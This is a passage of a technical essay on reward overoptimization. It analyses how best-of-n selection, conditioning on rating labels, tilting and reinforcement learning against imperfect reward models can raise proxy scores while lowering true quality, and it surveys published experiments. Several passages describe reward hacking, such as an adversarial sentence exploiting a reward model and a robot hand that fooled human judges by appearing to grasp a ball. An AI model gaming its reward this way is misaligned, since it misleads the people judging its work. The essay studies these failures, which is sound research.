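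One might hope to replace independence with something weaker, such as an unbiased proxy, whose errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in a footnote. Quality has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy is exactly right about outputs whose quality is below −1 or above 1, but for the ordinary outputs in between it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. So nearly all of the highest scores belong to ordinary outputs that got lucky. Mean quality is 0.74 in the top 37% of outputs by score, but only 0.34 in the top 5% and 0.32 in the top 2%. Here stronger selection lowers true quality substantially, although the errors are unbiased and have light tails. (The footnote gives the limit under ever stronger selection as 0. It should be 1, since normal noise eventually favors the best of the ordinary outputs, but the conclusion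 survives, because quality stays bounded where Theorem 6 would have it grow forever.)

When errors depend on quality, selection can also push quality below its starting level. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs unbiased errors that make the top-scoring outputs worse than random ones, for any distribution of quality with a finite mean and no lower limit. The worst outputs get huge errors, half of them positive and half negative, so the errors average zero. The outputs with positive errors fill the top of the ranking, and selection never picks the ones with negative errors.

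Theorists who don't assume independence have therefore had to limit the error's effect in other ways. They can bound how much more likely selection makes any bad output, or assume something about the error's average size.

### The bound behind quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed quantilizers for cases in which the score omits something important. MIRI's announcement of her paper gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market that takes no account of whether it causes a crash. Selection with a threshold can make any output at most 1/q times as common, and best-of-n can make it at most n times as common. The design relies on this bound, which holds whatever the errors are.

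An example from a forum debate about training on human feedback has a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. The base policy is equally likely to produce any of them. Conditioning on a reward above 99 leaves about 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, which therefore has a chance of about 1 in 10,000. Best-of-100 gives it almost exactly the same chance. The size of its reward makes no difference, because a reward of 100.1 would have put it in the same place in the ranking.

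Tilting does depend on the size of the reward. Its strength is set by β, with larger values tilting more gently, and β has to be above about 7,200 to keep the adversarial sentence below half of all output. At that setting the ordinary sentences have almost equal weights, and their mean reward rises only from 50 to 50.1. Setting β to 0.5 would raise that mean to 99.5, but the system would then produce the adversarial sentence practically every time. Unlike the threshold, no value of β both raises the mean reward of the ordinary sentences substantially and keeps the adversarial sentence below half of all output.

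The difference is entirely one of scale, since best-of-n is itself a form of tilting. It multiplies the probability of an output at percentile u by n·u^(n−1), which is the same as

n × exp[(n − 1) × log u]

so it is tilting with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). The logarithm of a percentile can't exceed zero, so no outlier can run away with the distribution. Developers can protect ordinary tilting in the same way, by clipping the rewards or converting them to percentiles.

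A limit on KL divergence, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning, doesn't provide the same protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. One such policy gives outputs with rewards above a very high threshold t a total probability of c/t, so they contribute at least c to the mean reward. As t increases, these outputs become rarer and the divergence shrinks towards zero, while the policy's ordinary outputs don't improve.

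The quantilizer bound is a multiple of the base policy's failure rate, so it rules out little when failures are common or selection is strict.

### Conditioning versus reinforcement learning

The same forum debate was about whether filtering a model's output is safer than reinforcement learning. Defenders of filtering argued that it preserves useful correlations in ordinary text, such as the tendency of answers that look well reasoned to be well reasoned. Reinforcement learning, they argued, could strengthen whatever produces the look without strengthening the reasoning. One participant illustrated this with two correlated normal variables. If you draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest first variable, the second will probably be high too. If you instead shift the mean of the first variable until a typical draw is equally high, the distribution of the second doesn't change.

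Critics replied that filtering may only seem safer because people rarely filter hard enough to match the ratings that reinforcement learning achieves. One suggested that conditioning has the worse extremal problem at equal ratings, because it can reach a high rating only through more and more extreme samples, while reinforcement learning can change how the model produces answers. A defender of filtering answered that extremes are harmful only if the highest approval rules out the highest usefulness, and expected some answers to have both. Another participant was less sure, because if raters prefer simple answers because they feel confident judging them, the answers with the highest approval could be simple and false.

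A more modest position in the debate was that nobody can say which method is worse without knowing the joint distribution of scores and true quality. This seems right for the ideal versions of the methods, because ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is tilting, and for a given prompt, tilting and conditioning both average the same curve of true quality against score percentile, with different weights.

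Real training can fall short of the ideal, so the worry about broken correlations applies to learned conditional models as well as to reinforcement learning. Training changes a conditional model's weights too, and nothing guarantees that prompting it for five stars will raise the appearance of good reasoning and the reasoning itself in the proportion found in the data.

### Conditioning on success

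Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on a yes-or-no success label can't lower the success rate. The proof for a single choice is short. Let Q(a) be the chance that action a succeeds, and let ρ be the overall success rate. By Bayes' rule, conditioning multiplies the probability of a by Q(a)/ρ. The new success rate is then the mean of Q² divided by ρ, which is

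ρ + var(Q) / ρ

A variance is never negative, so the success rate never falls, but it may hardly rise. Russo gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks between them at random succeeds half the time. The better arm produces 50.5% of those successes, so the conditioned player picks it with probability 0.505 and succeeds with probability 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would succeed with probability 0.505, so conditioning closes only 1% of the gap.

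For sequences of actions, such as the tokens of an answer, Russo shows that success conditioning exactly solves a trust-region problem, which is to improve the success rate as much as possible, to a first approximation, while staying within a set chi-squared divergence of the base policy. This divergence is the variance, under the base policy, of the factor by which each action's probability has changed. The user doesn't choose the size of the region, because the data determines it through "action-influence", the variance of Q divided by the square of its mean. At every step of the sequence, the relative improvement, the chi-squared divergence and the action-influence are equal. In the slot-machine example, all three are 0.0001. A developer who sees that conditioning has changed a model very little can therefore tell that it has improved the model very little.

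Limiting chi-squared divergence restricts rare actions more than limiting KL divergence does. The probability of a one-in-a-million action can rise to about 9.5% within a KL budget of 1 nat, but only to about 0.1% within a chi-squared budget of 1.

Russo also bounds how much imperfect training can reduce the success rate. For text generation, if a model's total log loss on successful answers exceeds the ideal by Δ nats per answer, its success rate is within √(Δ/2) of the exact conditional policy's. Even a model that seems almost perfectly trained, with an excess of 0.001 nats per token on 500-token answers, has a Δ of 0.5, so its success rate could be off by 50 percentage points in the worst case.

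A bigger limitation is that the theorem protects the label. If "success" means five stars, conditioning can't reduce the rate of five-star ratings, but it can reduce quality. Russo's analysis of return thresholds makes this precise. Suppose that each attempt earns a return between 0 and 1 and that the aim is a high average return. One faithful way to create labels is to call each attempt a success with probability equal to its return. Conditioning on this random label can't lower the mean return. The common practice, however, is to call an attempt a success if its return exceeds some threshold. Russo shows that the gain from a threshold label, relative to the gain from a faithful one, is

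√(threshold label's action-influence / faithful label's action-influence) × correlation

where the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two labels. So a threshold can amplify improvement because it separates the actions more sharply, but if the correlation turns negative, it amplifies harm.

His illustration has 100 slot-machine arms. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but are volatile, with returns clustered near 0 and 1. If all 99 have the same distribution, Beta(0.5, 0.5), which simplifies the arithmetic, picking at random gives a mean return of 0.504. Conditioning on a faithful label raises this to 0.507, and conditioning on a return above 0.8 raises it to 0.512. But conditioning on a return above 0.99 gives 0.501, which is worse than picking at random, because the reliable arm rarely returns that much and the volatile arms often do. That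 threshold admits the top 6% of attempts, which isn't extreme for best-of-n.

Returns that depend on luck are a known problem for agents in random environments, but luck can also affect quality labels for text. Software that computes a score always gives the same text the same one, while human ratings vary from rater to rater. Suppose half of all raters give one answer five stars and the rest give it one star, for an average of 3, while a fifth of raters give another answer five stars and the rest give it four, for an average of 4.2. If each answer in the dataset has a single rating, conditioning on five stars favors the divisive answer over the better one by a factor of 2.5. This happens even though every rater is honest, and averaging several ratings per answer would fix it.

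### Bounds from the average error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drop the independence assumption and assume only that the reward model is accurate on average, with mean squared error ε² over the base policy's outputs. Selection may favor the outputs with the largest errors, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error after selection is at most ε times the root mean square of the factors by which selection multiplies probabilities. This bound is ε/√q for a threshold and ε × n/√(2n − 1) for best-of-n.

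Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, which would require an excellent reward model. After best-of-64, mean proxy reward can exceed mean gold reward by at most 0.28, and the limit is the same for a threshold at the top 3.1%. After best-of-1,000, the limit is 1.12, which rules nothing out because the two means can differ by at most 1.

A reward model with ε = 0.05 could be perfectly accurate on 399 outputs out of 400 and give the highest possible score to the remaining one, which is worthless. Best-of-64 returns such an output 15% of the time, and best-of-400 returns one 63% of the time. A threshold at the top 1 in 400 returns only such outputs. Huang and colleagues prove that cases of roughly this kind exist for every large n, so the growth of the bound is not just an artifact of a loose proof.

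Their full guarantee compares best-of-n with any better policy that one might hope to match. The shortfall in gold reward is at most, up to constants,

R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

where R is the maximum reward. C is the coverage coefficient, the average over the better policy's outputs of how many times likelier each is than under the base policy. It is large when good outputs are rare in the base policy. The left-hand term shrinks with n, because more draws make it likelier that a good output is among the candidates. The right-hand term grows, because more draws also make it likelier that a badly overrated output is among them. With the best choice of n, the guaranteed shortfall scales as ε^(2/3), whereas the best possible method achieves a shortfall proportional to ε. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, that is 0.14 against 0.05.

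Huang and colleagues propose a method that reaches the better rate. It weights outputs in proportion to how far their score exceeds a cut-off, and gives outputs below the cut-off no weight. Ideally, this weighting maximizes proxy reward with a penalty on chi-squared divergence, which also appears in Russo's theorem. Extra draws help the method approximate this weighting more accurately without strengthening selection, so its guarantee never gets worse as n grows.

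Sriraman and Block replied in 2026 that this verdict on best-of-n depends on the choice of measures. (Block co-wrote both papers.) Developers usually train reward models on comparisons between pairs of outputs. Doubling every score also changes the squared error, although best-of-n would still select the same outputs. Sriraman and Block instead measure a reward model by how often it misjudges which of two base-policy outputs is better, and success by gold win rate, the chance that a method's output beats a fresh base-policy output. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the chi-squared method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

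That alternative is threshold conditioning. Sriraman and Block maximize mean proxy reward with a heavy penalty for making any output more than M times as common as under the base policy. They prove that the solution is exactly the base policy conditioned on the top 1/M of its outputs by proxy reward. The possible damage from the reward model's mistakes is proportional to M times its pairwise error rate, while for best-of-n it is proportional to n times that rate, with an extra logarithmic factor. The theory therefore gives best-of-n and threshold conditioning nearly the same guarantee, and both deteriorate if selection is too strong.

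However, win rate doesn't measure how bad a loss is. A disastrous answer and a slightly disappointing one each count as one loss, so a policy that is excellent in 99 cases and catastrophic in the hundredth has a high win rate. Sriraman and Block are probably right that win rate suits chat assistants, where the numerical scale of quality is partly a convention. But it's a poor choice when the main concern is a rare catastrophe, and the quantilizer bound or the expected-reward analysis is better in that case.

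The guarantees are also weak. If a reward model misjudges one pair in five, M times the error rate reaches 1 at M = 5, so the bound is uninformative for conditioning on the top 20% or any smaller fraction. Performance may still be improving at that point, since the bounds allow for the worst arrangement of errors and real errors may do far less harm. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible in practice to know how large n can get before overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt. Finding that point for a given reward model requires gold rewards for outputs near the top of its ranking.

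## Experiments that use a reward model as the ground truth

Having people supply gold rewards near the top of a proxy's ranking is expensive. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 12.5 million in all, for *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. A person judging one answer a minute would need about a hundred working years to judge them all. Generating the answers and scoring them with reward models took about 700 GPU-hours.

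Researchers often use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. A base policy writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model labels the better answer in each pair. The researchers train smaller proxy models on those labels. They then run best-of-n, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score for each prompt, and score the chosen answers with the gold model. Since another gold score costs almost nothing, they can plot the whole curve of gold score against n and repeat the experiment with a bigger proxy, more data or noisier labels.

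### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues introduced this design in 2022. Their policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on human demonstrations, and the main one had 1.2 billion parameters. The 6-billion-parameter gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained each proxy on 90,000 of them. They shifted the scores so that the base policy's average was zero, and scaled gold reward to a variance of one.

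As n grew, proxy reward kept rising while gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that gold reward under best-of-n follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and is back at the base policy's level at d = α/β. (A caption in their appendix gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum lies.)

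Two free constants can fit many curves, so this form's predictions are better evidence for it than its fit. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, before running best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the extrapolation held up well. In conditioning terms, the average cut at n = 60,000 keeps the top 1 in 30,000 outputs, which is much stricter than any rating human labellers are likely to use.

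The formula gives the peak's top fraction directly. By the equal-KL rule, the peak is at

q = exp[−(α/2β)²]

Gao and colleagues publish their fitted coefficients as plots, so the ratios below are only illustrations.

| α/β | n at the peak | Top fraction by equal KL | Top fraction by mean cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 10.5% | 7.7% |
| 4 | 147 | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | about 1,400 | 0.19% | 0.14% |

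The ratio is squared inside an exponential, so a modestly better proxy can support a much rarer label. This sensitivity also makes it hard to guess the useful top fraction for an untested proxy.

Overshooting the peak is fairly cheap, though. Gold reward is still at three quarters of its maximum when d is 1.5 times its value at the peak. With α/β = 3, that means going from n = 25 to about n = 430, or from the top 10.5% to the top 0.6%. The gain disappears entirely when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak, at about n = 22,000. If real labels behave like this, a developer who asks for a somewhat too exclusive label will lose part of the benefit and probably won't notice. (These are averages over prompts, and they can hide a few very bad answers.)

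The form can't hold for every n, because it implies that gold reward falls without limit as n grows, whereas best-of-n can never do worse than the worst answer the base policy gives. It describes the tested range well but is little help in predicting gold reward past 10 nats.

### What moves the peak

Proxy size had the cleanest effect. Holding the policy and the data fixed, Gao and colleagues found that both coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count, and that β fell as proxies got larger. They could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a given size. (They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, whose accuracy was near chance.)

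More training data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. Extra passes over the same data didn't help. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but found only weak support. Such a rule would be useful because measuring validation loss requires gold labels only for the held-out pairs.

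Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's mistakes sooner, though one might expect a more capable policy to do so. The larger policy started out better and gained less from selection, but the KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold reward were almost the same for both. If this generalizes, developers could find a usable label rarity with a small base policy and use it with a larger one, but two sizes are weak evidence that it does.

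### Does the fall come from extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues interpret the two coefficients, α and β, using the Goodhart taxonomy. Proxy reward under best-of-n is roughly linear in d, so the difference between its slope and α measures regressional Goodhart, the share of selection that acts on noise in the proxy. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

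The reading of α is well founded. In the simplest regressional model, the proxy equals gold plus independent normal error. Gold reward under best-of-n is then proportional to the average of the largest of n standard normal draws, which is between 1.28 and 1.33 times d for every n from 2 to 1,000. So regressional Goodhart by itself would give almost exactly R = αd, with no β term. If gold scores for a prompt are normal with a standard deviation of 1, a perfect proxy would have an α of about 1.3, and a proxy whose correlation with gold is 0.7 would have an α of about 0.9.

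So β measures a departure from the simple model, but it is less certain that the departure is extremal. In best-of-n, the selected answers come from the same policy that wrote the proxy's training pairs, so they are rare but never out of distribution in the ordinary sense. Their rarity may be enough to make the departure extremal, because the training set had 180,000 answers spread over a broad range of instructions and would have contained hardly anything like the answer selected from 60,000 for a single prompt.

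But the gold reward can also fall without unfamiliar outputs if the proxy's errors depend on quality, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of a proxy that is noisiest for outputs of middling quality. Gao and colleagues take the smooth decline of β with proxy size as a sign that larger proxies are more robust. That is plausible, but larger proxies are also more accurate about familiar answers, which could lower β too. A better test would be to add training pairs from the top of the proxy's own ranking and check whether β drops while α stays the same.

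This distinction affects how a developer who conditions on labels should fix the problem. If the problem comes from unfamiliar answers, collecting more verdicts on high-scoring answers should fix it. If it comes from erratic scores on mediocre answers, the developer needs several independent scores per answer.

### Reinforcement learning bends later

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted a slightly different form:

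R = d × (α − β × log d)

The logarithm makes the curve bend more slowly. When the two methods are compared at equal proxy reward, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n does, then peaks at a higher gold reward.

They also varied the penalty on KL divergence. At a given divergence, a stronger penalty raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward, so its effect on gold reward was about the same as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

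The best-of-n form is the natural guess for a conditional model's curve, because exact conditioning, like best-of-n, only reweights the base policy's outputs. But a learned conditional model has had its own training run, so its KL divergence may overstate how hard it selects, as with reinforcement learning. It is therefore safer to compare methods by the proxy reward their outputs achieve, which a developer can measure without gold labels.

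### How much data a rare label needs

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, using a larger and more modern version of Gao and colleagues' design. The gold model is a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For evaluation, a 4-billion-parameter policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

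For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues found the n that gave the highest average gold reward and recorded the gain over the base policy. This peak gain grew roughly as a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that this form and three alternatives explain in some of the study's settings.

| Proxy and labels | Selection | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
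|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, noiseless | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B, noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B, noiseless | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The peak clearly doesn't grow in proportion to M or √M. But log M fits about as well as √(log M), and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. With noiseless labels, statistical tests favor √(log M) for the two larger proxies and can't distinguish the two forms for the smallest. The fits are similar because √(log M) is nearly linear in log M between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The choice matters only for extrapolation, and returns diminish severely under both forms. Raising the peak again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take 150 million comparisons under log M and about 1.2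 billion under √(log M).

The noisy labels came from a random process that favors the better response more strongly the further apart the two gold scores are. It reversed 33.6% of the labels. The fits fell to between 0.947 and 0.963 (the 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract applies to noiseless labels), but the pattern remained. Tilting gave nearly the same fits as best-of-n, which is mild evidence that these results transfer to conditioning, since conditioning also reweights the same responses. However, the tilting used a pool of 8,192 responses per prompt, so no response could become more than 8,192 times as common. The extreme outliers that make tilting dangerous therefore had little chance to appear.

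Every training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so M grew only as prompts were added, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. The law may therefore describe the effect of more varied prompts rather than more comparisons. A developer who collects ten times as many comparisons on the same prompts may not see the same improvement.

#### From data to selection strength

Aouad and colleagues derive their law from a simple model in which gold rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, and a given prompt makes a fraction p of all possible responses relevant. They prove that no policy with a KL budget of K can gain more than

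σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with K holds because shifting the mean of a normal variable requires divergence. The part with M holds because M comparisons include at most 2M responses, about 2pM of which are relevant to the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. Even a perfect judge could only pick the best of those 2pM responses, and the best of that many normal draws is about σ√(2 log 2pM) above average.

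They also show that a well-designed dataset gets within a constant factor of the limit. The dataset contains comparisons of every pair among √(2M) responses, which reveal their full ranking. Noisy labels make the constant worse but don't change the growth rate.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow like log(pM). They don't discuss labels, but the step to labels is short, and what follows is an inference from their theorem. Setting a threshold's divergence, log(1/q), equal to log(pM) gives

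q = 1/(pM)

or p × M × q = 1. In words, a top label can usefully be so rare that the data contain about one top-labelled example relevant to the prompt, and making it any rarer gains nothing. The condition is close to common sense. A model can't learn what an outstanding answer to a tax question looks like from a dataset in which no outstanding answer has anything to do with tax.

The rule is much less useful for setting a specific threshold. Nobody has measured p, which Aouad and colleagues call a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over from one prompt to another. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, then q is 1 in 3,000. But their constructed dataset guarantees a budget of only log(p√(2M)), which gives about 1 in 8. Precise star ratings would bring the figure closer to 1 in 3,000, because M precise ratings rank M answers, while M comparisons rank only about √(2M) answers if every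 pair is compared. Real star ratings are coarse and noisy, though. The relative version of the rule is easier to defend, which is that ten times as much equally varied data makes the rarest useful label about three to ten times rarer.

The theorem also explains only why gold reward would level off, not why it would fall. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, so its average score for any policy equals that policy's average gold reward. Selecting harder on such a proxy can waste effort but can't lower the average gold reward. Trained proxies are worse than this ideal, and the theorem doesn't show how much worse or where the decline begins. The experiment doesn't settle this either, because Aouad and colleagues test how the height of the peak grows with M, not whether its location follows log(pM). A developer should treat 1/(pM) as an outer limit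 on label rarity, since the real peak may be at a much more common label.

The normal model is only approximate. Gold scores for four example prompts all had longer tails on the low side, most visibly for a creative-writing prompt. The good fit is therefore somewhat weaker confirmation of the theory, though it is somewhat more impressive as an empirical regularity.

### Combining several proxies

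If one proxy's mistakes cause the fall, combining several proxies might prevent it. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying the scoring layer's random starting weights and the order of examples. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the proxies between 7 million and 1.3 billion. They also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60% to 75% of the time.

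They tried three ways to combine the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last of these is

mean score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The idea behind the lowest score and the penalty is that an answer exploiting one model's quirk will usually fail to impress the other four.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and n up to 12,500, all three methods (averaging the scores, taking the lowest and penalizing variance) improved final gold reward over a typical single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty showed any overoptimization in that range. Averaging did overoptimize when the labels were noisy, presumably because one very high score can still raise the average. The improvements over a single proxy added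 to those from larger proxies and more data.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the conservative scores reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably.

An ensemble can only catch errors on which its members disagree. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of overrating a certain kind of bad answer. If their mistakes are independent, all five make them together once in 100,000 cases. If the mistakes come from a shared source, such as the same mislabelled training pairs or the same pretrained model, the lowest score is wrong just as often as any one model's. Coste and colleagues' five models shared both their data and their pretraining. The word "herding" in the title of Eisenstein and colleagues' later study, *Helping or Herding?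 Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, describes this problem well.

For quality labels, the analogous step is to collect several ratings of each answer and label it with the lowest rating, or with the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This changes the proxy before conditioning, so it should help both best-of-n and a conditional model. It won't help with faults that every rater overlooks.

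### Stopping before the decline

An alternative is to keep the imperfect proxy and select less hard. Khalaf and colleagues describe an algorithm called HedgeTune that finds the best n from a sample of outputs with both proxy and gold scores. It solves for the n at which the slope of the best-of-n curve is zero:

∫ g(u) × (1 + n × log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0, from u = 0 to u = 1

where g is the quality-by-percentile curve. The calibration happens once and needs no access to the language model, but it does need gold scores, perhaps from a stronger reward model that is too expensive to run on every candidate.

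In one constructed case, gold reward at percentile u is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u). Best-of-n peaks at n = 12 and n = 13, which tie. Converted to a threshold, that peak corresponds to the top 19% to 21% by equal KL and the top 14% to 15% by mean cut. Because the curve is known, we can also compute the best threshold directly, and it is the top 13.5%. The mean-cut rule therefore does well again, while equal KL suggests a label that is too common. As a fraction of the highest gold reward at any percentile, best-of-n reaches 0.68 at its peak, the best threshold reaches 0.80, and requesting exactly the 92nd percentile reaches almost 1.

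A developer who has the calibration sample can skip the conversion and raise the threshold until outputs at the threshold are as good as the average output above it. But the sample may be too small to locate that point reliably. If the best threshold is the top 1%, only ten of 1,000 gold-scored outputs are above it.

Trained proxies are less predictable than the constructed case. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies in Coste and colleagues' set-up on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25% label noise, using four random seeds per setting. In some runs gold reward rose and then fell, more markedly with noisy labels and smaller datasets. In others it fell from the first extra draw, so it was best not to select at all. In a few it stayed flat or declined at first and then rose at higher n.

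These varied results are a reason not to rely on one smooth curve for every proxy. They also reveal a weakness in the algorithm. When gold reward falls first and rises later, the slope is zero at the *worst* n, so a user has to check the curve on both sides of that point. Gao and colleagues' finding that more data helps is hard to reconcile with the runs that declined immediately, which Khalaf and colleagues associate with larger datasets. They suggest that errors may appear sooner in those proxies. With four seeds per setting and such small models, the pattern may be an accident of training.

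Khalaf and colleagues also tested a softer rule that draws n outputs and picks one at random, with higher-scoring outputs on the proxy more likely to be picked. In a test on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, they reversed the proxy's ranking within the top 5%. From about n = 50, the softer rule with a well-chosen setting beat plain best-of-n by about 10%. Conditioning on a less exclusive label should give similar protection, because it also keeps the highest scores from dominating.

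### What a gold model can't measure

These experiments treat the gold model as correct by definition, so they don't measure any gap between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. Their example is a robot hand in an earlier experiment with human feedback, which learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human judges approved, and a gold model trained on their judgments would have scored it highly too.

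A riddle in the paper's appendix shows how the gold model can misjudge answers. The prompt is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the proxy picks "A sponge", which is right and has a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it picks an answer about tornadoes, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it picks an answer about potholes that let in water and damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore rates the pothole answer above the sponge, though anyone who knows the riddle would prefer the sponge.

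The proxy and gold models may also be wrong in the same way. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models for both, and note that correlation between reward models could keep their results from transferring to real settings. If both models overvalue long answers, selection will favor long answers and the gold score will rise even if the answers are no better. Such shared errors would make the measured peak come later than the real one. Aouad and colleagues reduce this risk by using different model families for gold and proxy, though their gold model is still a substitute for human judgment.

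A developer who labels a dataset with a reward model's scores is using the same kind of proxy as these experiments, so the measured curves apply directly. When people assign the stars themselves, no learned proxy is involved in the labelling, so the labels don't contain the error that Gao and colleagues measured. They still contain the raters' own mistakes, but experiments with a synthetic gold model give no information about those. Whether a synthetic curve rises or falls is therefore no evidence about whether it is safe to ask a model for answers that people would give five stars.

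## Best-of-n experiments with human judges and checkable answers

To avoid using a second reward model as the gold measure, researchers can ask people to compare the selected outputs with others, or choose tasks with known answers and count how often the selected output is right. Human judgement is closer to what a star rating is meant to capture, but every data point costs money. Checking an answer costs almost nothing, so researchers can trace the whole curve of accuracy against n, but only for tasks such as mathematics and programming.

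### Summaries judged by people

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tested best-of-n with human judges up to n = 2,048. A 1.3-billion-parameter language model wrote candidate summaries of Reddit posts, a proxy picked one, and labellers compared it with the summary the post's writer had supplied. At n = 2,048 the average cut is the top 0.1% of candidates, which is stricter than most rating scales.

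The proxies were three reward models and ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. With ROUGE as the proxy, human preference peaked sooner and substantially lower than with any of the reward models, then fell much faster. Stiennon and colleagues plot the preference rates without listing them, so the ranking of the proxies is more certain than the position of any peak.

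One problem with ROUGE is that it becomes less informative as summaries improve. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but on only about 50% of pairs from a better model trained with human feedback, which is chance level. A crude quality label could similarly separate poor answers from decent ones but rank the decent ones at random. That would flatten the gold curve without making it fall.

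The reward models had odd weaknesses. For posts from a Reddit forum where people share embarrassing stories rather than seek advice, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored a good summary higher about two times in three when "What should I do?" was added to the end. The 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original summary three times in four. But when comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, the larger model preferred the single title only 58% of the time, against 85% for the smaller one. So a bigger proxy is not better at everything, and a large enough pool of candidates will include some that score well because of whatever fault remains.

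The paper's sharpest decline comes from reinforcement learning, not best-of-n. Stiennon and colleagues optimised policies increasingly strongly against an earlier reward model, until its predictions were negatively correlated with labellers' preferences. One of those policies had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n would need about 10¹⁰⁹ draws to reach that divergence, and no label in any dataset is that rare, so this collapse is poor evidence about exact conditioning. The paper's comparison of the two methods is more useful. At equal average proxy reward, labellers judged summaries from best-of-n and reinforcement learning to be of similar quality, although reinforcement learning had diverged further from the base policy. This is a further reason to compare methods by the proxy reward they reach.

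### Noise in human judgement

Human labels are noisy. On a subset of the summary comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Detecting small declines therefore requires a large sample. Distinguishing a preference rate of 68% from one of 65% by two standard errors takes about 2,000 comparisons at each value of n.

Random errors by the judges, though, flatten the curve without moving its peak, so the best n stays the same. If judges choose at random on a fifth of all comparisons, a true preference rate of 72.5% is measured as 68%, and all other points on the curve shrink toward 50% in the same proportion.

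Errors that judges share with the proxy are worse because they can hide a decline completely, as can also happen when the gold measure is another reward model. The proxies here were trained on labellers' comparisons, and a bias toward length is again a possible shared error. For the policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning, controlling for length lowered the human preference rate by about 5 percentage points. Labellers may have been right to prefer longer summaries, which cover more of the post, but we can't tell from a gold measure built from the same people's judgments.

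### WebGPT and a curve from one pool

*WebGPT* (2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to search the web and answer questions with references. The base policy imitated human demonstrators, and a reward model trained on about 16,000 comparisons picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 answers. With the largest model (175 billion parameters), people preferred the best-of-64 answer to an unselected one 68% of the time. They preferred it to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

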